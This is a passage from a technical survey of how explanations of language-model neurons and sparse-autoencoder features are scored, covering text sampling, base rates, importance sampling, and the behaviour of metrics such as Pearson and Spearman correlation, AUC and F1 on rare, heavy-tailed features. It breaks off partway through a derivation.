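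The same study used neurons whose function is known to test whether correct explanations outrank wrong ones. On a measure where 1 means that every correct explanation scores above every wrong one, the correlation metric scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Top-and-random sampling also uses fewer inputs, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of the mixture and the sample size. In practice, the mixture usually comes with a small sample, because people use it so that they can test on few texts.

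The mixture causes another problem, because a scorer can do well just by telling strong texts from random ones. Chen splits the pooled correlation into two parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts, computed after subtracting each text's mean from its activations and predictions, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' mean activations and mean predictions. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. If a scorer predicts one value per text, its predictions have no variance within texts, so only the between-text term remains, and the overall correlation can still reach $\eta$.

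For 400 neurons in OpenAI's released data, assigning every token its text's true mean activation would score 0.288 on average. GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five strongest texts first, and a rule that used only this order scored 0.227. Chen devised that rule after seeing the data, and these results don't show that GPT-4 used such a shortcut. But a moderate correlation on a set of top-activating and random texts is weak evidence that the explanation identifies the right tokens. Reporting $r_w$ separately would show how much of the score comes from within the texts.

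The choice of texts can also change a comparison between models. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) tested CRATE, a type of language model designed to have sparser neurons, against GPT-2. For the 12-layer versions, the average scores (correlations, apparently multiplied by 100) were:

| Texts used for scoring | CRATE | GPT-2 | CRATE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
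| Top-and-random | 6.80 | 6.34 | 7% |
| Random only | 5.12 | 2.67 | 92% |
| Anthropic's method, with much shorter excerpts | 8.88 | 8.65 | 3% |

The paper attributes CRATE's large lead on random text to its neurons staying inactive on irrelevant words. In smaller models, training an SAE on CRATE lowered its score under top-and-random sampling but raised it under Anthropic's method. The two methods differed in excerpt length as well as in the mix of texts, so both may have contributed to the reversal.

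Where the excerpts begin and end also affects the score. Neuronpedia stores 17-token excerpts centred on the strongest activation. Chen found that 91.3% of a sample of these had their peak on the middle token, and that predicting 1 there and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.732 without using any explanation. Cutting excerpts at random positions removes this clue.

### Sampling every level of activation

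Drawing the same number of texts from each quantile of a feature's activations tests whether an explanation holds beyond the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues draw 100 activating excerpts this way, ten from each decile. Because every decile contains the same number of activations, the unweighted average over the 100 excerpts estimates recall over all the feature's activations. It would not if the researcher instead divided the range of activation values into ten equal intervals. For a heavy-tailed feature, the top interval might contain three texts and the bottom interval thousands, yet each would count for a tenth of the score.

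Weak activations are harder to interpret. EleutherAI observed that they tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent, especially in smaller SAEs. A low score on the bottom activation deciles may therefore mean either that the explanation is too narrow or that the feature has no clear meaning at that level. Reporting accuracy separately for each decile at least shows where the failures are.

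With 40 excerpts for the explainer and 100 for the scorer, the method also needs at least 140 activating excerpts per feature, and many features in the larger SAE had fewer than that in 10 million tokens. Sampling by quantile also does not change the inactive half of the test. In the "stop" example, it showed that the narrow explanation was too narrow, but the broad one still got a perfect score.

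### Base rates and near misses

Balanced test sets make false alarms look much less serious than they are. Suppose that an explanation has a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, meaning that it wrongly matches a tenth of inactive passages. If a share $\pi$ of all passages activate the feature, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

On a half-and-half test set, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the precision is 0.9. If the feature is instead active in 1% of 10,000 passages, the explanation correctly matches 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly matches 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so its precision falls to 90/1,080, or 0.083. For a feature active in 0.01% of passages, precision would be below 0.001. Balanced accuracy is 0.9 in all three cases.

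If the feature is active in 1% of passages, precision can reach 0.9 only if the false alarm rate is about 0.1% or lower. A hundred random inactive passages are too few to show that the rate is this low, because even if none of them produces a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would put precision at 0.23.

One solution is to reduce the computation each prediction needs, so that a much larger sample can be tested. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as scorer, and replaces written explanations with short token patterns. For each example, the method finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the feature at half its original strength or more, then tests which tokens it can replace with a wildcard. Matching these patterns against text doesn't require a language model. One feature's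 pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had only 0.06 and 0.05. The patterns capture only simple features, however, so a poor result may reflect the method's limits.

*Near-miss negatives* are texts that resemble activating texts but do not activate the feature. Using them makes the test harder without changing the written explanation. EleutherAI looked for them among texts that activate a feature's neighbours, the features with the most similar directions in the SAE. These texts are good candidates because large SAEs often split one concept among several closely related features. EleutherAI also suggested replacing an activating word with a synonym that does not activate the feature, or having a language model write counterexamples. It expected writing counterexamples to be difficult, since models are not good at producing text that almost contains a concept.

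A text that activates a neighbour may also activate the feature itself, so the researcher has to check the recorded activations before using the text as a negative example. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this overlap and put its results in an appendix. Random negatives remain common. In November 2026, *DECODE* scored explanations against randomly sampled inactive examples.

Near misses also make scores harder to compare. A larger SAE's features may have closer neighbours, which would make their test harder than a smaller SAE's. Accuracy on near misses also doesn't measure how often an explanation would be wrong in ordinary text. In the "stop" example, the broad explanation wrongly matches every near miss, but near misses make up only 0.09% of all passages. Activating passages make up 0.01%, so the explanation's precision is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. This calculation requires the share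 of each kind of text, which is lost if a researcher records only the final score.

### Importance sampling with reweighting

With *importance sampling*, the researcher draws informative texts more often than they naturally occur, then corrects the score by giving each one less weight. If text $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ under the chosen scheme, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$, so a text that the scheme makes 50 times as likely to be drawn counts one fiftieth as much.

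Top-and-random sampling oversamples in the same way but omits the weights. Adding them would not make a small test reliable. If half the texts come from the top 0.2%, each text outside that group would need about 500 times the weight of one inside it. The estimate of false alarms would still depend almost entirely on the 25 random texts, as before. A better scheme also oversamples texts that the explanation is likely to match but that don't activate the feature.

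In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues designed a test for explanations of neurons in image networks in which people judge whether the explanation fits each image. The score is the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations across the whole collection. Labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600.

For neuron $k$ and explanation $t$, the ideal scheme draws each image in proportion to its contribution to the correlation:

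$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_{ki}\,\bar c_{ti}|$$

Here $\bar a_{ki}$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_{ti}$ is the label for whether the explanation fits the image, both measured from their means. The labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images with text, supplies a guess. A fifth of the probability goes to uniform sampling:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

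The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, even if SigLIP wrongly rules it out. It also caps the weights at five, because $q(x)$ is never less than a fifth of $p(x)$.

Raters' mistakes create another base-rate problem. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept is present in 5% of images and three raters all say it is present in one, Bayes' rule gives a 66% probability that they are right. If two say yes and one says no, the probability that the concept is present falls to 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. *Beyond Top Activations* uses these probabilities instead of votes, and in its preferred version SigLIP also supplies the starting probability for each image.

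Guided sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the new treatment of ratings reduced the number of raters per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 40. A study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000.

The savings depend on how well the guide model recognises the concept. Where SigLIP did hardly better than chance, guided sampling was barely more accurate than uniform sampling. Using SigLIP's judgements alone gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study, so at this budget human raters reduced the error only modestly. In a simulation on images, sampling by activation strength without a guide model also clearly beat uniform sampling. For text, the embedding models described in the previous section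 might serve as the guide.

Scoring over the full range of activations also affected which explainers did well. The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one of the five designed to fit all activation levels. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, which the study attributes partly to their focus on the inputs that produce the strongest activations. The best average correlation was only about 0.2.

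## Turning predictions into a score for one feature

Once the scorer has predicted a feature's activations, a statistic turns the real and predicted values into the feature score. The choice of statistic can change which explanation scores best. The table below applies eleven statistics to the invented clinic sentence and its three explanations from the first section. Higher values are better for all but the two error measures, where lower is better.

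| Statistic | The word *disease* | Names of diseases | Medical language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Explained variance | 0.47 | 0.94 | −1.09 |
| Mean squared error | 6.8 | 0.8 | 26.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
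| AUC | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Mean activation difference | 8.89 | 8.75 | 4.00 |

Nine of the eleven metrics rank "names of diseases" first. AUC ranks "medical language" first, which matches all three active tokens and only two of the seven inactive ones. Mean activation difference ranks "the word *disease*" first by a narrow margin. That explanation matches only one token, which has the strongest activation in the sentence.

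### Formulas, ranges and chance values

In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the real activation on input $i$ (a token or a passage), $p_i$ is the prediction, $n$ is the number of inputs, and bars stand for means. The last column gives the value to expect from predictions unrelated to the feature.

| Statistic | Formula | Range | Chance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | $\frac{\sum(a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum(p_i-\bar p)^2}}$ | −1 to 1 | 0 |
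| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks of $a$ and $p$ | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | $\frac{\sum a_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2\,\sum p_i^2}}$ | −1 to 1 | Above 0 for non-negative values |
| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum(a_i-p_i)^2$ | 0 upwards | No fixed value |
| Mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum\lvert a_i-p_i\rvert$ | 0 upwards | No fixed value |
| Explained variance | $1-\frac{\sum(a_i-p_i)^2}{\sum(a_i-\bar a)^2}$ | 1 downwards | 0 or below |

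Spearman correlation measures only how well the predictions put the inputs in the right order. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. The two error measures give the typical size of an error, and squaring gives large errors more weight. Explained variance compares the squared error with that of a scorer that always predicts the feature's mean activation. That scorer gets 0, and "medical language" scores below 0 in the example.

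For the other statistics, each input counts as either active or inactive. TP (true positives) is the number of active inputs that the explanation matches, FP (false positives) is the number of inactive inputs it matches, FN (false negatives) is the number of active inputs it doesn't match, and TN (true negatives) is the number of inactive inputs it doesn't match. The share of inputs that are active is $\pi$.

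| Statistic | Formula | Range | Chance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0 to 1 | $\pi$ |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 to 1 | Share of inputs matched |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 to 1 | $\pi$, if the explanation matches a share $\pi$ of inputs |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0 to 1 | About $\pi/2$ for a rare feature, on the same condition |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / $n$ | 0 to 1 | Near 1 if activations and matches are both rare |
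| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | Share of active–inactive pairs in which the active input has the higher prediction, with ties counting half | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | $\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$ | 0 to 1 | $\pi$ |
| Mean activation difference | Mean $a$ on matched inputs minus mean $a$ on unmatched ones | Unlimited | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. IoU is the number of inputs that are both active and matched, divided by the number that are at least one of the two. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is computed by lowering the cut-off for a positive prediction one step at a time and measuring the precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ at each step $k$, with $R_0 = 0$. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is computed similarly, but uses the share of inactive inputs wrongly matched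 in place of precision.

Cosine similarity, like Pearson correlation, ignores the scale of the predictions. Spearman, AUC and AUPRC use only the order of the predictions. The error measures and explained variance depend on scale. Halving the predictions for "medical language" raises its explained variance from −1.09 to 0.27, even though the explanation is the same. Its Pearson correlation stays at 0.56.

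Scorers rarely predict in the feature's own units. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe image neurons as weighted sums of concepts, such as a sum that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. They choose the weights by minimising squared error on training images, but use Pearson correlation for the final score on held-out images. Because correlation ignores scale, this allows a fair comparison with older methods, which give only one concept and predict the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is in the image.

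Metrics also differ in the thresholds they need. Precision, recall, F1, IoU and both kinds of accuracy need a cut-off for the real activations and another for the predictions. AUC and AUPRC need one only for the real activations, and mean activation difference needs one only for the predictions. The correlations, cosine similarity, the error measures and explained variance need no cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron as active for a fixed top share of its activations, and usually tune that share on a small validation set. Zero is a natural cut-off for SAE features, but it treats the weakest nonzero activation the same as the strongest.

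F1 and IoU always rank explanations of the same feature in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But their averages over several features can rank methods differently. For example, a method with IoUs of 0 and 1 on two features has a higher mean IoU than a method with 0.45 on both (0.50 against 0.45), but a lower mean F1 (0.50 against 0.62).

Precision and recall also swap names if a researcher treats the concept as the ground truth and the neuron as its detector. A 2015 study of image networks used "precision" for what most researchers who study explanations call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore label the swapped versions of balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC "inverse".

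### The "pets" neuron

An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why neither precision nor recall is enough. A neuron is active on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
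| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score outright. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall, because both match every picture that activates the neuron, and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, because none of the three matches a picture that doesn't activate it.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics. Both tests start with the concept that correctly describes a neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it. The Missing Labels Test removes each input from the list with 50% probability, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the length of the list by adding random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score after either change.

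The study used eight sets of real units. Four were sets of output neurons, two from image classifiers and two from GPT-2 models, where the correct concept is the class or token that the neuron predicts. Two more were sets of hidden neurons in image classifiers, and the last two were sets of units trained to detect named attributes of birds. The study also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly, with the concept present in anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. After rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1, the study counted a neuron as a success if its score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to succeed on more than 90% of neurons in each test, for both real and ideal neurons.

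The table gives the average success rates on real neurons.

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | Borderline |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails on broad explanations |
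| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails on broad explanations |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails on broad explanations |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails on narrow explanations |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fails on narrow explanations |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fails on narrow explanations |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Fails on narrow explanations |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails on both |
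| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fails on both |

The remaining two metrics, the Pearson and Spearman correlations on top-and-random samples, both fail. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) rewards matching the most active inputs and subtracts a penalty for matching inputs in general, so whether it passes depends on the size of that penalty. Inverse AUPRC fails only when the feature is active on about half of the inputs.

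EleutherAI described simulation scoring as biased towards recall, which would favour broad explanations. The tests suggest that the bias comes from the usual choice of texts rather than from the correlation, since Pearson correlation passes them when the texts are sampled uniformly.

Results were weaker than the averages on the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, where the Missing Labels Test lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons and AUPRC for 84%. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity were the only metrics above 90% on both tests in all eight sets. F1 and IoU had an advantage on the hidden neurons, because the study treated the concept with the highest IoU for each neuron as the "correct" one.

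Poor explanations written by a person or model differ somewhat from random changes to a list, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image classifier with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The five passing metrics stayed above 90%. AUC and balanced accuracy still failed the Extra Labels Test, although AUC rose from 17% to 52% and balanced accuracy from 0% to 65%, presumably because a real broader category often adds far more images than doubling the list does.

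### Why accuracy and AUC fail on rare features

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens. The table compares an exact explanation with one that also matches 1,000 inactive tokens, one that matches only half the active tokens, and one that matches nothing.

| Metric | Exact | Too broad | Too narrow | Matches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
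| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Undefined |

Accuracy is nearly perfect in every column because at least 998,000 tokens are inactive and unmatched, and all of them count as correct. AUC does fall for the narrow explanation, since it gives the active tokens as much total weight as the inactive ones. But the broad explanation's 1,000 false alarms are a small share of the 999,000 inactive tokens, so they lower AUC by only 0.0005 even though they make up half of that explanation's matches.

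In general, doubling the number of matches for an exact explanation lowers accuracy by $\pi$ and AUC by $\pi/(2(1-\pi))$. Both drops approach zero as the feature gets rarer. F1 always falls by a third and IoU by half, because their formulas leave out true negatives.

The cut-off of 0.001 in the label tests is arbitrary. For one image classifier, lowering it to 0.0001 raised AUC's success rate on the Extra Labels Test from 29% to 85%. But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that AUC will still fail at any fixed cut-off if the feature is rare enough, because its score will fall by less than the cut-off. On a sample of ordinary size, sampling error also hides differences that small.

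AUC has the same expected value whatever share of the test passages is active, so testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages doesn't solve the problem for AUC. F1 and AUPRC, like precision, change with that share. Random guessing would give an expected AUPRC of 0.5 if half the passages are active and 0.001 if one in 1,000 is, so an AUPRC means little unless the share of active passages is reported with it.

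### Ranking explanations of neurons with known functions

Passing the label tests shows only that a metric reacts to certain faults. The ranking test from the previous section is stronger because it checks whether the metric can identify the correct concepts for neurons whose function is known. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated the correct pairs from the rest. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives nearly 0.

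The study averaged the results over ten setups. Three of them, all with the same ImageNet classifier, show where the differences come from. The first uses the 1,000 image classes and their true labels. The second adds 400 broader classes, such as groups of animals, and matching neurons. The third keeps the broader classes but replaces the true labels with guesses from SigLIP, the image-and-text model from the previous section.

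| Metric | Average of ten setups | Single classes | Broader classes added | Broader classes, SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
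| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Almost any metric works when the wrong concepts have nothing in common with the right one, but the metrics perform differently when some candidates are broader or narrower versions of others. Recall's performance then drops to 0.08, because a broad class includes everything that activates a neuron for one of its members. Mean activation difference has the opposite weakness. A neuron for a broad class is strongly active on each narrower class within it, so the narrower classes score about as well as the correct one.

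Pearson had the best average rank, 1.6 out of 17, followed by cosine similarity at 2.3 and AUPRC at 3.9. With SigLIP's imperfect labels, however, AUPRC beat Pearson in both ImageNet setups. Metrics that use the full range of activations generally did better than those that reduce them to active and inactive, possibly, according to the study, because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

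Adding a constant to every activation can change cosine similarity, a flaw that these results don't show. When the study added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons in one network, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other metrics stayed the same. (The paper's text gives the figures as 0.99 and 0.01.) The constant has no functional importance, since the next layer can cancel it, but it makes the neuron look active on everything, so cosine similarity favours concepts that are nearly always present. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting the means. The two metrics hardly differ for a rare SAE feature, because it is zero on most tokens and its mean is therefore close to zero relative to its active values.

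The ranking also shows that a metric can pass the label tests and still score poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues combined pairs of metrics by their harmonic mean, as F1 combines precision and recall. The combination of recall and inverse AUC passed both tests on ideal neurons. It scored 0.89 with the broader classes and true labels, but only 0.008 with SigLIP's labels.

Most neurons in the ranking were output neurons, and the others were units trained to detect a named concept. For both kinds, the correct explanation is a yes-or-no concept. Hidden neurons and SAE features may behave differently, as the study acknowledges. Neither experiment tested whether a metric gives credit for predicting the right activation strength.

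### Pearson or Spearman

Spearman's near-zero result is surprising, because both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used it to score SAE features. The explanation lies in what happens to the inactive inputs. Spearman ranks every input, and an output neuron gives a slightly different tiny value to each image that doesn't contain its class. Those differences mean nothing, yet they decide almost all of the ranks. If an explanation matches exactly the right inputs and the inactive inputs all have different values, the Spearman correlation on a large sample is only

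$$\sqrt{3\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

With present-or-absent labels, the highest Spearman correlation a perfect explanation can reach is 0.52 for a feature active on 10% of inputs, 0.17 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. Each ImageNet class is present in 0.1% of the images, so even a perfect explanation can score only slightly higher than an unrelated one. Spearman did much better, with a ranking result of 0.42, on one set of bird-attribute neurons where each concept appears in at least 5% of images.

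An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens. Spearman is usually computed by giving tied values the average of their ranks, so all those zeros share one rank and add no noise. When both lists contain only two values, Spearman with averaged ties is identical to Pearson. Yet in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, Pearson passed on the ideal neurons, whose activations are all 0 or 1, and Spearman failed. This suggests that the calculation gave tied inputs different ranks. Spearman's result of 0.09 therefore overstates the case against using it for SAE features, provided the software averages ties and the scorer predicts exactly zero on most tokens.

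Even then, Spearman depends little on activation strength in a natural sample of text. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, the ranks of its weakest and strongest activations differ by only about 0.2% of the gap between active and inactive tokens. The predictions are ranked too, so Spearman penalises a scorer for predicting 1 instead of 0 on many inactive tokens almost as much as for predicting 10, whereas Pearson penalises the smaller mistake less.

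Both groups avoided these problems by testing on samples with many more active inputs than natural text has. In 2023, Anthropic had Claude predict activations for each feature, on a scale of 0 to 9, in 60 nine-token excerpts. Half of the excerpts came from across the range of activation strengths. Pearson and Spearman correlations gave almost identical distributions of scores and led to the same conclusions. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, both correlations were undefined, and Anthropic recorded a score of 0.

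Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a simpler task in 2025. They gave a scorer sequences from the top of a feature's activation range, from each quantile and from text that did not activate the feature. For each sequence, the scorer estimated the feature's highest activation on any token, rounded to one of a few levels. The feature's score was the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true levels. They present this as standard practice, in line with Bills and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues, and do not argue specifically for a rank correlation, although Bills and colleagues used Pearson correlation.

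Ranks suit such data in some ways. A scorer's "8" need not mean twice as much as its "4", and a single very large activation, which can dominate a Pearson correlation, takes up only one place in the order. A scale with few levels produces many ties, but tied values can be given the average of their ranks.

The sampling removes the objection about inactive inputs only by changing what the score describes. When Anthropic also weighted its excerpts to restore the natural frequency of activations, many SAE features had Spearman scores close to zero, while the scores of neurons, which are active more often, changed less. Nearly all the weight had moved to random excerpts, on which even a few false alarms greatly lower the score of a rare feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found that top-and-random sampling raised Spearman's ranking result from 0.09 to 0.34, still well below Pearson's 0.66. Those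 samples are a harsher test of Spearman than the wider ranges of activation that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used.

Pearson correlation is safer than Spearman for a sample that reflects natural text. Spearman is more useful on the active inputs alone, where it measures how well the explanation predicts which activations are stronger. Precision and recall on the full sample can then measure how well the explanation identifies the active inputs.

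## How a few large activations decide one feature's score

Pearson correlation did best in the previous section's tests, but it gives unusually large activations far more influence than ordinary ones. A token with activation 20 contributes about 400 times as much to a sparse feature's variance as a token with activation 1. How much this distorts a feature's score depends on how uneven its activations are.

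### How heavy the tails are

A common measure of heavy tails is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of }(a-\bar a)^4}{\sigma_a^4}$$

A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme values raise a distribution's kurtosis. Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as *excess kurtosis*.

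Most neurons do not look heavy-tailed on this measure. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were "universal", meaning that their activations closely matched those of some neuron in the other models. These neurons had very high kurtosis because they were usually negative and occasionally strongly positive. The other neurons usually had a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. These kurtosis values describe each neuron's input before its nonlinearity, which squeezes negative values towards zero, so the activations that a scorer predicts are less bell-shaped.

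Tails also differ between layers. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 454 layers of models for language, images, proteins and DNA, and found excess kurtosis below about 0.3 in most of them. Over 100,000 samples from a normal distribution, the largest value should be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 8 of the protein model ESM3, the largest value along one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 29, where excess kurtosis was 1.11, the median maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0. ESM3's early and late layers were close to normal, while another protein model, ESM2-650M, had heavy tails only in its earliest layers.

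Simon and colleagues measured random directions, and trained SAE features should have heavier tails. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that interference from many other active features should add up to roughly normal noise along any direction, so a real feature should stand out by its heavy tail. The paper has only weak evidence that heavier tails go with higher interpretability scores. Its table gives a correlation with the score of 0.15 for kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and 0.20 for skew (how lopsided the distribution is), while its text gives 0.24 and 0.19. Part of the correlation may come from the use of top-and-random sampling, because a scorer can then do well on a heavy-tailed feature by predicting only its peaks.

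The evidence on how SAE activations are distributed is mostly informal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports anecdotally that the distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that an SAE feature can activate at a very wide range of strengths.

High kurtosis over all tokens is not a reliable sign that a sparse feature has a few unusually large activations, because kurtosis also rises when a feature is rarely active. A feature that is active on 11 of 1,000 tokens, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of 89 although its active values do not vary. The *coefficient of variation* (CV) of the non-zero activations, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, is more useful. It is 0 for that feature, and computing it requires only the recorded activations, with no calls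 to a language model.

### One peak in a thousand tokens

Suppose that, over 1,000 tokens, a disease feature has an activation of 20 on "malaria", 1 on each of ten other disease names and 0 on the other 989. The table compares two explanations, assuming that the scorer applies each one literally and predicts the right strength wherever the explanation matches. The last column is for a scorer that predicts zero everywhere.

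| Measure | "Malaria" | "Diseases other than malaria" | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active tokens matched | 1 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.988 | 0.152 | Undefined |
| Mean squared error | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.410 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Median absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation "malaria" misses ten of the eleven active tokens but still gets a nearly perfect correlation. The explanations rank in the same order under mean squared error, where "diseases other than malaria" scores hardly better than predicting nothing. The order is also the same under mean absolute error, but the gap narrows to a factor of two.

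Switching to the median doesn't help. At least 989 of the 1,000 errors are zero in every column, so the median error is zero even for a scorer that never predicts an activation. Discarding the largest 1% of errors before averaging has a similar problem, because both explanations then get a perfect score.

A short formula shows how large a peak has to be to dominate. When a feature is rare and the scorer predicts the same value on each of the $m$ tokens in a matched set $S$, the correlation is approximately

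$$r \approx \frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{\sqrt{m\,\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Matching one peak of height $h$ therefore scores higher than matching $k$ tokens with activation 1 whenever $h$ is greater than $\sqrt{k}$. A peak of 3.2 is enough to outweigh ten such tokens, and a peak just above 10 outweighs a hundred.

Matching the peak can also make up for false alarms. An explanation that matches "malaria" and three tokens on which the feature is inactive scores 0.492. "Names of diseases" matches all eleven active tokens and no others, but scores only 0.445 if the scorer predicts the same strength for each name.

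The score also depends on whether the sample includes the peak. A random half of the 1,000 tokens has an even chance of including it. The explanation "diseases other than malaria" scores around 0.1 if the peak is included and 1 if it isn't. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M. They did not trace this to large activations, though features with uneven activations would produce such an effect.

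### How much on/off prediction captures

Paulo and colleagues defend yes-or-no tasks by arguing that an on/off predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance. They compare such features to data with an excess of zeros, which statisticians often model in two parts, one for the zeros and one for the nonzero values. They do not measure how the variance divides between the two parts, but a short derivation gives the split for any feature.

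Let $\pi$ be the firing rate, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the non-zero activations, so that CV = $s/\mu$. The mean activation over all tokens is $\pi\mu$ and the mean squared activation is $\pi(\mu^2+s^2)$, so the total variance is

$$\text{Var}(a) = \pi(\mu^2+s^2) - \pi^2\mu^2$$

The best on/off predictor gives $\mu$ on every active token and 0 on every other. Its own variance is $\pi\mu^2-\pi^2\mu^2$. Its errors average to zero on the active tokens and are all zero on the others, so the share of variance that it captures is the ratio of the two variances:

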